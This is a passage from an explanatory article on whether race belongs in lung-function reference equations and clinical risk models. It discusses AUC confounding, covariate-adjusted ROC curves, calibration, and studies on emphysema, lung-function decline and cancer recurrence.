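The agreement follows from a general result. Kallus and Zhou note that no ranking has a higher AUC than a ranking by true risk. When the same score means the same risk in both groups, and a lower score means a higher risk, the score ranks everybody by the best estimate of risk that lung function and group membership can provide. If the score predicted the outcome more strongly in one group than in the other, no single shift would make the risks equal at every score, and the two tests could favour slightly different shifts.

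A shift that brings the risks at equal scores closer together will usually also raise the AUC, so a higher AUC and equal risk at equal scores are not independent evidence for a race-neutral equation.

In this example, the best shift depends only on the ratio of the outcome odds in the two groups and on how far apart cases and controls score within each group. It does not depend on how much air healthy members of A or B can blow out. If the outcome were equally common in both groups, the best shift would be zero. If the two groups' rates were swapped, so that the outcome was more common in A, the best shift would raise B's scores by 1.62. Each of the three outcomes would therefore require a different reference equation, even though the people and their lungs were the same.

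A worse test also requires a bigger shift, because each point of the score accounts for less of the gap in outcomes. If cases scored only 0.25 lower than controls, the best shift would be 3.24 standard deviations.

A high AUC reveals little about what is normal, as the last row of the table shows. An equation that put every member of B below every member of A would classify healthy people in B as severely ill, yet its AUC of 0.666 is higher than the AUC for the unshifted scores or for the scores with the moderate shift of 0.6.

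The outcome gap would lead to the right shift in one case, where damaged lungs caused all of B's extra outcomes. Two people who had lost the same amount of lung function would then have the same risk, so the shift that made equal scores carry equal risk would match the damage. The AUCs in the table would be the same whether or not lung damage caused all the extra outcomes.

### The same calculation with age

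The calculation works for any characteristic that an equation leaves out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the people in a study are young and half are old, and that 2% of the young and 30% of the old die during follow-up. Within each age group, those who die score 0.5 lower on average than those who survive. If the equation accounts for age, the AUC is 0.638, as before. An equation that ignores age lowers the old group's scores by 1.5 relative to the young group's, and the AUC rises to 0.783.

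About 94% of the deaths are in the old group, and 58% of the survivors are young. So 547 of every 1,000 pairs match an old person who died with a young one who survived, and only 26 match a young person who died with an old one who survived. After the shift, 92% of the 547 are in the right order. Age group alone, without any lung test, would give an AUC of 0.760.

This AUC is close to the naive equation's 0.787 for death within ten years. The highest possible AUC would be 0.819, with a shift of 6.1 standard deviations, but a shift that large would make a healthy old person look far sicker than most patients with severe lung disease.

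The two examples use the same formula, but the odds of the outcome are 21 times as high in the old group as in the young one, and only 2.25 times as high in B as in A. The distortion from race is therefore likely to be much smaller than the distortion from age, but so are the differences that researchers are trying to interpret.

*Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* (White and Rapsomaniki, 2014) examined a model that predicts heart attacks and strokes from age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, using data on 349,137 people in 82 studies. The same model had a higher C statistic in studies whose participants varied more in age. Adjusting the C statistic to reflect comparisons between people of the same age removed that pattern. The adjustment lowered the C statistic in 77 of the 82 studies, by as much as 0.21.

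### Comparing people within the same group

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing people only with others in the same group. The simplest way is to calculate the AUC within each group and average the results, which gives a stratified AUC.

Researchers can also use matching, where they pair each case with a control of the same age or race and compare only the two members of each pair. Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026), in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, used matching to test whether models that detect COPD from voice were detecting age instead. They reanalysed recordings from 68 Swedish participants. An earlier paper had described the participants as matched on age to within five years, but 8 of the 37 controls had no case within five years of their age. In the full data, a formula based only on age did as well as the best voice model.

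Kafentzis and Arvaniti then repeatedly drew subsets in which each case had a control of similar age. Age alone now had an AUC of 0.51, about chance, while voice models that did not use age still reached 0.717. The interval is wide, from 0.552 to 0.859, because each subset had only about two dozen pairs. The result still suggests that the voice carries some information about the disease or the recording conditions, since the researchers could not rule out an effect of the latter.

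Matching does not help if researchers then compare all cases with all controls. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, warn that an unadjusted analysis of a matched study makes a test look less accurate than it is. In the example with groups A and B, suppose researchers match each case with a control from the same group but then pool the groups for the comparison. The AUC is 0.638 without a shift and 0.633 with a shift of 0.6. Any shift in either direction would lower the AUC, so the design itself favours the race-specific equation.

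Janes and Pepe's own remedy is the covariate-adjusted ROC curve. An ordinary ROC curve shows, for every possible cut-off, the share of cases that a test detects against the share of controls that it wrongly flags, and the AUC is the area under it. The covariate-adjusted curve gives each group its own cut-off, chosen so that the test wrongly flags the same share of controls in every group. Researchers can calculate it in three steps:

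1. Within each group, find the distribution of scores among the controls.
2. Replace each person's score with its percentile in that distribution.
3. Draw an ordinary ROC curve from the percentiles.

The area under this curve is the chance that a case scores worse than a control from the same group. Janes and Pepe use the PSA blood test for prostate cancer to illustrate why the comparison should be made within a group. PSA rises with age and men with prostate cancer tend to be older, so some of the test's apparent accuracy is due to age.

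The method also works for continuous characteristics such as age. Exact matches on these are rare, but researchers can model how the controls' scores change with the characteristic. Hammouri, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *ROC Analysis with Covariate Adjustment Using Neural Network Models*, did this for physical activity as a predictor of death. They point out that an activity level worrying in a 30-year-old may be normal at 80. They estimated separate ROC curves for different ages and body mass indexes, and found that how well activity predicted death depended strongly on both.

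### Looking at the cross-group pairs separately

Researchers can report the AUC for pairs that cross groups separately instead of discarding those pairs. Kallus and Zhou call this the xAUC. Any two groups have two xAUCs, because the patient who had the outcome can come from either group.

They tested the idea on data about criminal defendants from the COMPAS dispute. They trained a model to rank people who did not reoffend above people who committed a violent offence. Its accuracy was similar within each racial group, with an AUC of 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for White defendants. But these within-group AUCs did not show how differently the model performed when it compared people across groups. It correctly ranked 81% of pairs in which the person who did not reoffend was White and the person who did was Black, but only 60% of pairs in which the races were reversed.

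In the invented example, both cross-group AUCs are 0.638 without a shift. Lowering B's values by 0.6 raises the AUC to 0.782 for cases from B against controls from A, and reduces it to 0.472 for cases from A against controls from B. If the values were lung function, a patient from A who later died would look healthier than a survivor from B more than half the time.

Unlike the pooled AUC, cross-group AUCs show who gains and who loses from a shift, but they don't show how large the shift should be. They are equal when there is no shift, and they are 0.933 and 0.214 at the shift that gives equal risk at equal scores. Kallus and Zhou's model had a large gap between its two cross-group AUCs even though its predicted risks were about right for both races. Anyone who treats the gap as a fault is asking for something close to separation, where the same share of cases is missed in each group, and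 must then accept unequal risks at the same score.

### What is left after adjusting for race

Adjusting for race removes the confounding from the comparison of GLI-2012 and GLI-Global, but it also removes nearly everything the comparison was meant to test. In the invented example, the stratified AUC is 0.638 for every shift in the table, even the one that puts all of B below all of A. The covariate-adjusted AUC is the same, because a shift moves B's controls as far as B's cases and leaves every percentile unchanged.

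The covariate-adjusted method replaces a person's score with a percentile among controls of the same race, which is very close to what a race-specific reference equation does. Researchers who adjusted GLI-Global scores this way would in effect turn them back into race-specific scores before testing them. They would then find that the global and race-specific equations perform about equally well, but because the adjustment makes this result predictable, it would not be evidence that the equations are equally valid.

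Kafentzis and Arvaniti did not face this difficulty because they were asking whether a voice recording predicts COPD among people of the same age, which a comparison within age groups is enough to test. Similarly, comparisons within racial groups can show whether FEV1 predicts death among Black patients and among White patients. The dispute over race in lung-function testing is about where one group's scores should lie relative to the other's, which comparisons within groups cannot show.

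Researchers therefore face the same dilemma as with survival models. If they leave race out of the analysis, the AUC depends on the gap in outcomes, and if they adjust for race, it barely differs between the two equations.

Within-group AUCs are still useful for comparing equations that differ in more than a group shift. Researchers can use them to compare two ways of accounting for height, for example, or a z-score with FEV1Q, provided they also deal with age. Within-group AUCs are less useful for comparing accuracy between groups. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) shows that each group's AUC gives most weight to the cut-offs where its scores lie. If a doctor applies one lower limit of normal to everybody, that cut-off may count heavily in one group's AUC and hardly at all in the other's.

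As a remedy, the paper suggests comparing the groups at the cut-off used in practice, by subtracting the share of controls flagged from the share of cases flagged. Unlike the AUC, this difference changes when all of a group's scores shift by the same amount. Suppose the average control scores zero before any shift, and the cut-off is the usual −1.645. In group B, the test then flags 13% of cases and 5% of controls, a difference of 8 percentage points. Lowering all of B's scores by 0.6 raises these figures to 29% and 15%, a difference of 14 points.

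Lowering A by 0.6 would improve A's figures by exactly the same amount, so the improvement does not support the shift by showing that the equation's predictions for people in B were too low. It shows only that a cut-off at the 5th percentile misses most cases in both groups.

As a compromise, researchers could adjust for some of the reasons outcomes differ between groups, such as smoking, income or access to medical care, but not for race itself. The equations would still be distinguishable, but the best shift would depend on which factors were adjusted for. If adjustment reduced the odds ratio between B and A from 2.25 to 1.5, and the score predicted the outcome as strongly as before, the shift that gave equal risk at equal scores would fall from 1.62 to 0.81. Researchers would have to justify each adjustment by arguing that the factor causes deaths without damaging the lungs. This is hard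 to argue for smoking, which causes deaths and also damages the lungs.

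## Whether the gap in outcomes reflects damaged lungs

Smoking, polluted air, dusty work and childhood chest infections can all shorten a life, both by damaging the lungs and in other ways. On average, Black Americans have a lower FEV1 than White Americans and die earlier. Disputes over outcome validation are mostly about how these two facts are connected.

At least three arrangements of cause and effect would produce both:

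- Harmful exposures → smaller or damaged lungs → earlier death.
- Harmless differences in body build → smaller lungs. Separately, poverty and poor medical care → earlier death.
- Harmful exposures → smaller lungs. The same exposures → earlier death, through the heart or other organs.

If lung damage causes the earlier deaths, a race-specific equation treats that damage as normal, while GLI-Global's scores predict death across racial groups because they reflect it. An article from PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, raises the possibility that race-based equations are "effectively normalizing lung damage" from dirtier air and dirtier jobs. The American Thoracic Society (2023) was similarly concerned that using race "may mask the effects of differential exposures".

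If the difference in lung size is harmless, the lower scores that GLI-Global gives Black patients are not a sign of damaged lungs, and they predict death only because they correlate with race. Miller, Graham and Thompson described this confounding in their letter.

In the third arrangement, Black Americans' lungs are smaller than they would have been in better conditions, so a race-specific equation sets their expected lung function too low, but small lungs do not cause the deaths. Death rates are therefore a poor guide to how much higher the expected value should be. Ekström and Mannino come close to this view when they suggest that adverse exposures, rather than respiratory disease, may explain the lower lung function of many Black adults.

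All three may be partly true. In the earlier example, lowering Black patients' scores by 0.8 standard deviations cancelled out a death rate 23% higher than White patients'. Suppose damage accounts for only 0.4 standard deviations of the gap in lung function. An equation that counted only this damage as abnormal would lower Black patients' scores by 0.4, which corresponds to an 11% higher death rate. Causes outside the lungs would raise the death rate by a further 11%. A researcher who looked for equal risk at equal scores would still choose a shift of 0.8, twice the correct one.

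Adjusting death rates for social conditions does not show whether the gap reflects damaged lungs. TechTarget's *Social Determinants of Health Explain Half of Racial Health Disparities* describes a Johns Hopkins analysis of 7,000 adults aged 45 to 84. Black participants had a 34% higher risk of death than White participants, which fell to 16% after the researchers adjusted for social conditions. Those conditions could have caused the extra deaths by damaging people's lungs or without affecting their lungs.

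Counting only respiratory events does not show whether the gap in outcomes reflects damaged lungs, because those events depend partly on access to care. AAAAI's *Socioeconomic disparities explain racial differences in severe asthma exacerbation risk* (2025) lists low income and limited access to good health care among the influences on asthma outcomes.

### How much of the gap has social causes

Some researchers have tried to measure the causes of the gap in lung function without using data on deaths. *Social Determinants of Health and Racial Disparities in Lung Function* (Adibi and colleagues, 2025) used the 2007–2012 rounds of NHANES and attributed 26.3% of the difference in FEV1 between Black and White American adults to social conditions, and 6.6% of the difference between Asian and White adults.

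The 26.3% estimate depends on which conditions the survey recorded. NHANES examines each participant once, so it has little information about the air that a 50-year-old breathed as a child. If early exposures matter, the estimate is probably too low. It could also be too high, because poor lungs may reduce what people earn.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi compare this estimate with the share that would have to be true for GLI-Global to be right. They treat a person's measured lung function as an ideal value minus a deficit caused by harmful conditions. If social harm explained none of the gap between Black and White people, the right expected value for a Black patient would be the one from GLI-2012's Black equation. If it explained the whole gap, the right value would be the one from the White equation. GLI-Global's value lies between the two, and its position implies a share:

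implied share = (GLI-Global − GLI-2012 Black) ÷ (GLI-2012 White − GLI-2012 Black)

For P. R., the firefighter with the cough, this is (3.10 − 2.84) ÷ (3.33 − 2.84), or about 53%. The share varies with age, sex and height, so Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated a single figure for the 2,089 Black adults in their NHANES sample. They gradually moved the expected values from the Black equation towards the White one, recalculating everyone's z-score, to find where the scores were closest to GLI-Global's. The best match was at 62%, or 63% when they used percent of predicted instead of z-scores.

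The 62% therefore comes from the equation and isn't evidence about anyone's lungs. It is an unintended side effect of giving the four groups equal weight in GLI-Global. The same calculation gives an implied share of 39% for Asian adults, about six times the estimate of 6.6%.

If the 26.3% is roughly right, the FEV1 predicted for healthy Black adults is too high in GLI-Global and too low in GLI-2012. P. R.'s expected FEV1 would be 2.97 litres. Assuming healthy people vary as much as they do in GLI-Global, his lower limit would be about 2.23 litres, which puts his 2.26 litres just inside the normal range. He would fall below that range only if social harm explained more than about a third of the gap, and nobody knows that share precisely.

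Even the correct share would describe only the lungs that Black adults would have if they had lived with White adults' average exposures. Those lungs would still have some damage, because White people also breathe polluted air.

### Sitting height and early growth

Two people who are both 165 cm tall can have chests of different sizes, because one may have longer legs and a shorter trunk. The reference equations include standing height but not trunk length. Harik-Khan and colleagues reported in 2001 that sitting height, which leaves out the legs, accounted for at least 35% of the Black–White difference in lung function. Harik-Khan, Muller and Wise (2004), in *Racial Difference in Lung Function in African-American and White Children*, studied the same question in children and also considered social conditions, nutrition and the environment.

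If a shorter trunk is harmless, damage can explain at most 65% of the gap. GLI-Global implies that damage explains 62%, which would then be right only if damage explained nearly all of that 65%.

The usual reply is that social conditions affect body proportions, so adjusting for proportions hides some of the harm that researchers want to detect. *Socioeconomic Status and Longitudinal Lung Function of Healthy Mexican Children* supports the premise. Children from families with lower incomes or less educated parents had lower lung function, were shorter for their age, and had a higher ratio of sitting height to standing height.

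But this result counts against the reply. In Mexico, poverty was associated with relatively short legs, whereas the sitting-height explanation says that Black Americans have relatively short trunks. If poverty has the same effect in the United States, it narrows the observed difference in proportions. Some other early hardship could still shorten the trunk, but the Mexican study isn't evidence of that.

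The same study found that most of the effect of social status on lung function came through reduced height. Both GLI-2012 and GLI-Global adjust for height, so a child whose growth was stunted by poverty gets a lower expected value and may have a z-score close to zero, which is average. GLI-Global, like GLI-2012, therefore counts some of the harm done by poverty as normal.

The evidence on body build is mixed. Non, Bailey and colleagues (2023) found in *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* that replacing height with other body measurements did not reduce the racial differences among healthy people who had never smoked.

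Comparisons outside the United States do not suggest a single cause either. Saad, Patel and colleagues (2017) studied 112 White and South Asian British university students in *Explaining ethnic disparities in lung function among young adults*. The two groups had similar birth weights and parental social backgrounds, but their forced vital capacity (FVC) differed. This was a small pilot study, but it is some evidence that present or parental income does not explain every such gap.

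India provides evidence on the other side. *Challenges in Collating Spirometry Reference Data for South-Asian Children* describes marked changes in children's growth and lung function over 50 years, which is too fast for a genetic explanation. Lung function was also lower in rural Indian children than in urban ones, but social conditions had little effect among children in Britain, perhaps because poverty matters mainly below some threshold. The researchers derived separate adjustment factors for children in poorer conditions so that doctors would not diagnose disease in healthy children or miss it in well-nourished ones. But adjusting for poverty, like adjusting for race, can make the effects of deprivation look normal.

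*Geographical variation in lung function* grouped study centres around the world by how FVC varied with age, sex and height. The two Caribbean centres fell into the same group as those in sub-Saharan Africa, even though Trinidad and Tobago is a high-income country where much of the population has South Asian ancestry. Neither national income nor ancestry alone would have predicted this grouping.

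Cooper and Stanojevic (2024), in *Is lung function in a race against time?*, attribute the differences between populations to a "myriad exposures over the life course". Non and colleagues also doubt that genetic data would settle what causes them, because people who share an ancestry tend to share an environment. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a link between ancestry and lung volume as proof of a genetic cause, but it doesn't show that the cause is environmental.

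### Emphysema in people with normal test results

Emphysema destroys the small air sacs in the lungs. A CT scan can show this damage directly, unlike a record of a death or a hospital admission. Researchers can therefore use scans to check whether people with the same score have the same amount of visible damage, which they can't determine from an AUC for death.

MDedge's *Race-specific spirometry may miss emphysema diagnoses* reports on 2,674 Black and White participants in CARDIA, an American study that began in 1985. Gabrielle Liu and her colleagues looked for emphysema in people whose spirometry was normal by several definitions. The table shows the percentage who had emphysema. The FEV1 percentages come from race-specific equations.

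| Normal by this definition | Black men | White men | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEV1/FVC ratio | 12.3% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| FEV1 80–99% of predicted | 15.5% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| FEV1 100–120% of predicted | 13.9% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Among men with the same race-specific FEV1, Black participants had several times as much emphysema as White participants. The differences in the 80–99% range remained after the researchers accounted for age, smoking and other factors. This is better evidence of hidden lung damage than any comparison of death rates.

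But the race term in the equation can explain only part of the difference. If a White equation's predicted values are about 15% higher, a Black man at 100–120% of his race-specific value would be at roughly 87–104% of the White value. White men at 80–99% had a 4.0% rate of emphysema, far below the 13.9% for Black men. Liu and colleagues also found that race-neutral equations reduced the disparities but did not eliminate them. The first row of the table supports this too, because the choice of equation hardly affects the ratio.

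Much of the problem seems to be that spirometry misses emphysema, whichever equation doctors use. In Northwestern University's *Gold standard lung function test misses lung disease* (2022), Kalhan, one of the researchers, says breathing tests "probably won't cut it" for finding lung disease early.

Emphysema is also too rare to explain the average gap in FEV1. Among men with a normal ratio, about 8 more in every 100 had emphysema in the Black group than in the White group. Even if those eight men had lost their entire FEV1, the group's average would have fallen by only about 8%, compared with the GLI-2012 race term of 15% for men. If damage explains most of the gap, it must be a kind that was not counted on these scans, such as lungs that never grew to full size.

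The participants had their scans five years before their spirometry, so the study missed any emphysema that developed in between. According to MDedge, the researchers think this probably made emphysema look less common than it was. The delay could also have changed the size of the measured racial difference if emphysema developed faster in one group.

### Scans and breathlessness in smokers

Non and colleagues used scans to compare the equations directly. They built new reference equations from healthy people who had never smoked, 3,700 from NHANES and 419 from COPDGene, an American study of smokers and lung disease. Some of the equations included race, and others were "race-free", meaning they were built without using race at all, whereas GLI-Global uses race to weight the data.

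They then applied these equations and the published ones to current and former smokers in COPDGene. A scan counted as abnormal if it showed emphysema in more than 5% of the lung, trapped air in more than 15%, or airway walls above a set thickness. When the researchers used each equation's lower limit of normal to predict an abnormal scan, sensitivity and specificity differed by no more than 9% between equations, and the AUCs were similar. Models that also included smoking history and the FEV1/FVC ratio fitted about equally well with any equation. Models of breathlessness fitted slightly better with the race-neutral and race-free equations, but Non and colleagues consider the clinical significance unclear.

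They conclude that race-specific equations have no demonstrable clinical benefit, and they believe that missing disease in Black patients is more dangerous than overdiagnosing it. The result is enough to justify removing the race term for anyone who thinks it should be kept only if it is shown to help.

This is weaker evidence of hidden damage. If Black smokers had abnormal scans much more often than White smokers with the same race-specific score, lowering Black smokers' scores should have raised the pooled AUC. The AUC did not clearly rise, though differences in age or smoking history between the groups could have hidden an increase. The separate results for Black and White smokers can't help, because shifting a whole group's scores doesn't change the ranking within that group.

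The healthy participants in COPDGene provide more direct evidence about lung damage, although only 77 of them were Black. These 77 had a lower median FEV1 than the White participants (2.62 litres against 2.92) and thicker airway walls, but less emphysema on their scans. Thick walls could be a sign of past irritation or an ordinary feature of some people's healthy airways, and one scan cannot show which.

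### Following the same patients over time

Lung function falls with age, and many lung diseases make it fall faster. Decline is measured by comparing each patient's result with their own earlier one, so a harmless difference in lung size between groups largely cancels out. It doesn't cancel out in an AUC for predicting death, which compares patients who died with patients who survived.

*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on 24,662 patients at a Boston hospital, 988 of them Black. Each had taken at least two tests, and half were followed for 2.6 years or less. The researchers classified each patient's first FEV1 with both equations. GLI-Global moved 110 Black patients from normal to abnormal and 1,808 White patients from abnormal to normal. If the new classifications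 are right, the 110 should lose lung function like patients with lung disease, and the 1,808 like healthy people.

The table shows the average yearly loss of FEV1 as a percentage of the first measurement, with 95% intervals.

| Classification of first FEV1 | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal by both equations | 1.59% (0.89–2.29) | 1.97% (1.69–2.26) |
| Changed by GLI-Global | 2.06% (0.64–3.47) | 1.82% (1.08–2.55) |
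| Abnormal by both equations | 1.89% (1.19–2.58) | 2.45% (2.11–2.80) |

As predicted, the reclassified Black patients lost FEV1 on average about as fast as those with abnormal results under both equations, and the reclassified White patients lost it about as slowly as those with normal results under both. Vyas and colleagues take this as a sign that the new classifications are accurate, though they call their findings preliminary.

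The data don't support much confidence. The interval for the 110 reclassified Black patients runs from 0.64% to 3.47%, which includes the averages for the other two groups. Among Black patients, those with a clearly abnormal FEV1 declined only slightly faster than those with a normal one, so the rate of decline can't show which of these two groups the reclassified patients belong with.

Expressing the loss as a percentage of the first measurement may also exaggerate decline in people with small volumes. A loss of 40 millilitres is 2% of 2 litres but 1.3% of 3 litres. People with an abnormal FEV1 start from smaller volumes than otherwise similar people with a normal one, so they would show a faster percentage decline even if everyone lost the same volume.

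FVC did not follow the pattern. The reclassified Black patients lost 1.08% a year, slightly less than the 1.16% lost by those with a normal FVC. In both racial groups, FVC declined most slowly in patients whose FVC was abnormal under both equations. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the sickest patients may have died or stopped coming for tests, so the average would reflect the healthier ones who remained, but they had no death records to check this.

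A larger study with longer follow-up could show whether the reclassified patients have a disease that is getting worse. But it would miss damage that ended in childhood, because lungs that stayed small as a result may then lose function at the normal rate.

### When one equation serves as the answer key

Counting how many people an equation reclassifies doesn't show whether they are ill. Chang and colleagues found that GLI-Global reclassified 39% of the Black children they studied from normal to reduced FEV1, with 90% of the predicted value as the cutoff. The proportion was nearly the same in all three study groups, as one would expect from a shift that applies to every Black child.

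Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues (2025), in *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, compared equations on the records of 9,147 White, Black and Hispanic patients at a Californian medical centre. They report that 45% of the Black patients whom GLI-Global, a race-neutral equation, classified as having airway obstruction did not have it. The equation also missed 27% of the Black patients who did have it. They conclude that removing race leads to more misdiagnosis.

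But a "false discovery" here is a patient whom GLI-Global classifies as obstructed and the race-specific GLI-2012 equation does not. Because the study uses GLI-2012 as the benchmark, every disagreement counts as an error by GLI-Global. With GLI-Global as the benchmark, GLI-2012 would have missed 45% of obstruction in the same patients, and 27% of its findings of obstruction would have been false. These rates measure how often the equations disagree, and treating them as GLI-Global's error rates assumes that GLI-2012 is right.

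Some of the disagreements may concern which abnormal pattern a patient has rather than whether he is ill. Zavorsky and colleagues count a patient as obstructed only if his ratio is low and his FVC is normal. A Black patient with a low ratio can therefore stop counting as obstructed when GLI-Global reclassifies his FVC as below normal, because he then has a mixed pattern of obstruction and possible restriction. The study would record a missed case, although his doctor would still see an abnormal result.

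The results for restriction show how much the benchmark matters. GLI-Global raised the number of Black patients with a restrictive pattern from 153 to 278 out of 976. Zavorsky and colleagues count the additional cases as false positives and project at least 18,564 incorrect diagnoses a year among Black Americans. Moffett and colleagues found a similar increase at another hospital and interpreted it as fewer missed cases. Zavorsky and colleagues acknowledge the other interpretation and defend their own by pointing out that equations with a race term fit the data better.

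To show this, they built their own equations from 3,771 of the patients whose spirometry was normal. Including race improved a standard measure of fit that penalises extra terms, by enough to count as very strong evidence for including it. The practical gain was small. Race explained at most 4% of the variation, and the typical error for Black and White patients fell from 0.36 to 0.33 litres. That improvement was not statistically significant in one of the two tests they applied.

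The 45% figure did not reappear when the researchers used their own equations. Leaving out race then produced no false discoveries of obstruction among Black patients, but it missed 44% of cases. Only 7 of 367 patients changed category. For restriction, 90% of the findings in Black patients were false by the race-specific standard, in a sample the researchers had chosen because GLI-Global classified everyone's results as normal.

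The better fit is probably real. Non and colleagues also found that including race improved the fit in healthy people, and their NHANES equation predicts an FEV1 about 16% lower for a Black adult than for a White adult of the same age, sex and height. But a better fit shows only that average volumes differ, which both sides accept. The same difference would appear whether polluted air had damaged Black Americans' lungs or their chests were smaller without any harm to their health.

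To make the error rates meaningful, researchers could use CT scans and full lung tests as an independent benchmark. They could test Black patients whom the two equations classify differently and compare them with White patients who have the same race-specific score. If the Black patients had more disease, GLI-2012 would be missing it. If they had no more than the White patients, most of GLI-Global's extra findings would be false alarms by that standard, though some of these patients might still have small lungs because of childhood hardship.

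## Models built to predict risk

A risk model, unlike a reference equation, predicts an event that researchers can observe, such as a heart attack or the return of a cancer, so Miller, Graham and Thompson's objection to outcome validation is much weaker here. Poverty and poor medical care may be no guide to the health of a person's lungs, but they raise the risk of dying, so a model of that risk should reflect them. A doctor considering a drug to prevent heart attacks needs to know how likely a heart attack is, and the reason for that risk matters only if it changes how well the drug works.

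*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) starts from the distinction between prediction and causation. Its 31 premises and recommendations come from a panel of 14 experts in fields including medicine, statistics, ethics and law. They write that a prediction needs only a correlation that holds up in similar patients. A variable's coefficient in a good risk model can even have the opposite sign from its true causal effect. On this view, a race term stands in for causes that nobody has measured well, and including it makes no claim about biology. The panel still worries that patients and doctors will read it as a biological claim.

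Among Americans with prediabetes, Black patients are about 35% more likely than White patients to develop diabetes. A model fitted to data from 1.1 million patients without using race underestimates Black patients' risk. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients at highest predicted risk, Black patients would receive 31% of the offers under this model and 51% under a model that included race. The model without race would rank some White patients above Black patients whose risk was higher.

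### Calibration

The AUC would be a poor way to find this fault because it measures only how well a model ranks people by risk, and the predicted risks themselves also have to be right. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have the outcome. It is calibrated within a group if the same is true of that group's members.

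A model that is calibrated within every group also meets sufficiency, which means that people with the same score have the same risk, whatever their group. Calibration is stricter because the scores must also match the actual risk. A model that reported half of everyone's true risk would still meet sufficiency, but doctors who relied on its numbers would treat too few people.

In the invented example below, group A has 9,000 members and group B has 1,000. Half of each group has a risk factor, such as diabetes.

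| | People | Share who have the outcome | Model 1 predicts | Model 2 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without the risk factor | 4,500 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| B, without the risk factor | 500 | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| A, with the risk factor | 4,500 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| B, with the risk factor | 500 | 30% | 30% | 16% |

Both models put the four rows in the same order, so they have the same AUC overall (0.663) and the same AUC within each group. But Model 2 predicts 110 outcomes in group B, where 200 occur. If doctors use Model 2 and treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 7.5%, they leave 500 members of group B untreated whose true risk is 10%.

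Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, removed race from a model that American doctors can use to decide how often a woman needs a mammogram and whether she needs extra scans. In data on 931,186 women, the overall AUC fell only from 0.682 to 0.677, and among Black women it rose slightly, from 0.653 to 0.656.

Among women screened every year, however, the model without race predicted only 61% as many advanced cancers as Black women developed, and 128% as many as Asian women developed. Among the women who developed advanced cancer, removing race lowered the share rated at intermediate or high risk from 75% to 48% for Black women and raised it from 6% to 17% for Asian women.

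The original model's predictions matched the observed total exactly in every group because the model had a term for each group and was tested on the data used to fit it. New patients would be a harder test. But testing on the same data cannot explain why the AUC hardly changed when race was removed, while the model without race missed 39% of the expected cancers in one group.

### Colorectal cancer that comes back

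Doctors monitor patients after colorectal cancer surgery in case the disease returns, and a risk model can help them decide how closely. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) built four such models for 4,230 patients who had surgery in one Californian health system between 2008 and 2013. The cancer returned within three years in 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 9.5% of White patients.

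One model left race out. Another included it and let its effect vary with the stage of the cancer. A third let race change the effect of every variable, and the fourth consisted of four separate models, one for each group. The researchers tested each model on patients whose data they had not used to fit it.

The table compares the first two. A missed recurrence is a patient whose cancer returned despite a predicted risk below 5%. A false alarm is a patient whose cancer did not return despite a predicted risk above 5%.

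| | AUC, race left out | AUC, race included | Missed, race left out | Missed, race included | False alarms, race left out | False alarms, race included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.76 | 0.76 | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 0.79 | 0.76 | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 0.72 | 0.71 | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 0.72 | 0.71 | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
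| All | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7.2% | 7.3% | 68.2% | 69.9% |

The model without race ranked patients by risk more accurately among Black patients (AUC 0.79) than within any other group, but it was worst calibrated for them. Khor and colleagues measured calibration by its slope, which is how much the observed risk rises for each percentage point of predicted risk. A perfect model has a slope of 1. The slope for Black patients was 1.51 (interval 1.08 to 1.93), so the model tended to overstate risk for low-risk patients and understate it for high-risk patients. Including race brought the slope to 1.09 but lowered the AUC to 0.76. Choosing between the models by their AUCs for Black patients would therefore have favored the one that was worse calibrated for them.

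Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures, one of which was the gap between the highest and lowest AUC. No group's AUC rose, and the gap shrank mainly because the AUC for Black patients fell.

The impossibility theorem applies here too, so error rates also need careful interpretation. Ladin and colleagues simulated two groups in which 7.1% and 13.0% of people have the outcome, and tested the formula that had generated the data, so its predictions could not have been better. At a 10% threshold, the formula still detected 42% of cases in one group and 78% in the other. They therefore recommend checking calibration in each group and do not treat unequal error rates as proof of a fault.

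Including race barely changed the overall rate of missed recurrences, but it meant missing roughly ten more among White patients and roughly ten fewer among all other patients combined. A 5% threshold implies that missing a recurrence is 19 times as harmful as monitoring a patient needlessly. With that weighting, including race slightly increased the net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients but slightly reduced it for Black and White patients and for patients overall. Monitoring all Hispanic patients closely would have been better for them than following any of the four models.

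The two more complex models did worse, with an AUC of 0.73 overall and 0.68 for Hispanic and Asian patients. Khor and colleagues suspect that the groups were too small for models with so many terms. In a small group, a race term can correct one error and add another, and the AUC does not reliably show either change.

### Counting the decisions that change

Better predictions help patients only if they lead to better decisions. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the value of including race by which decisions change and how much those changes are worth.

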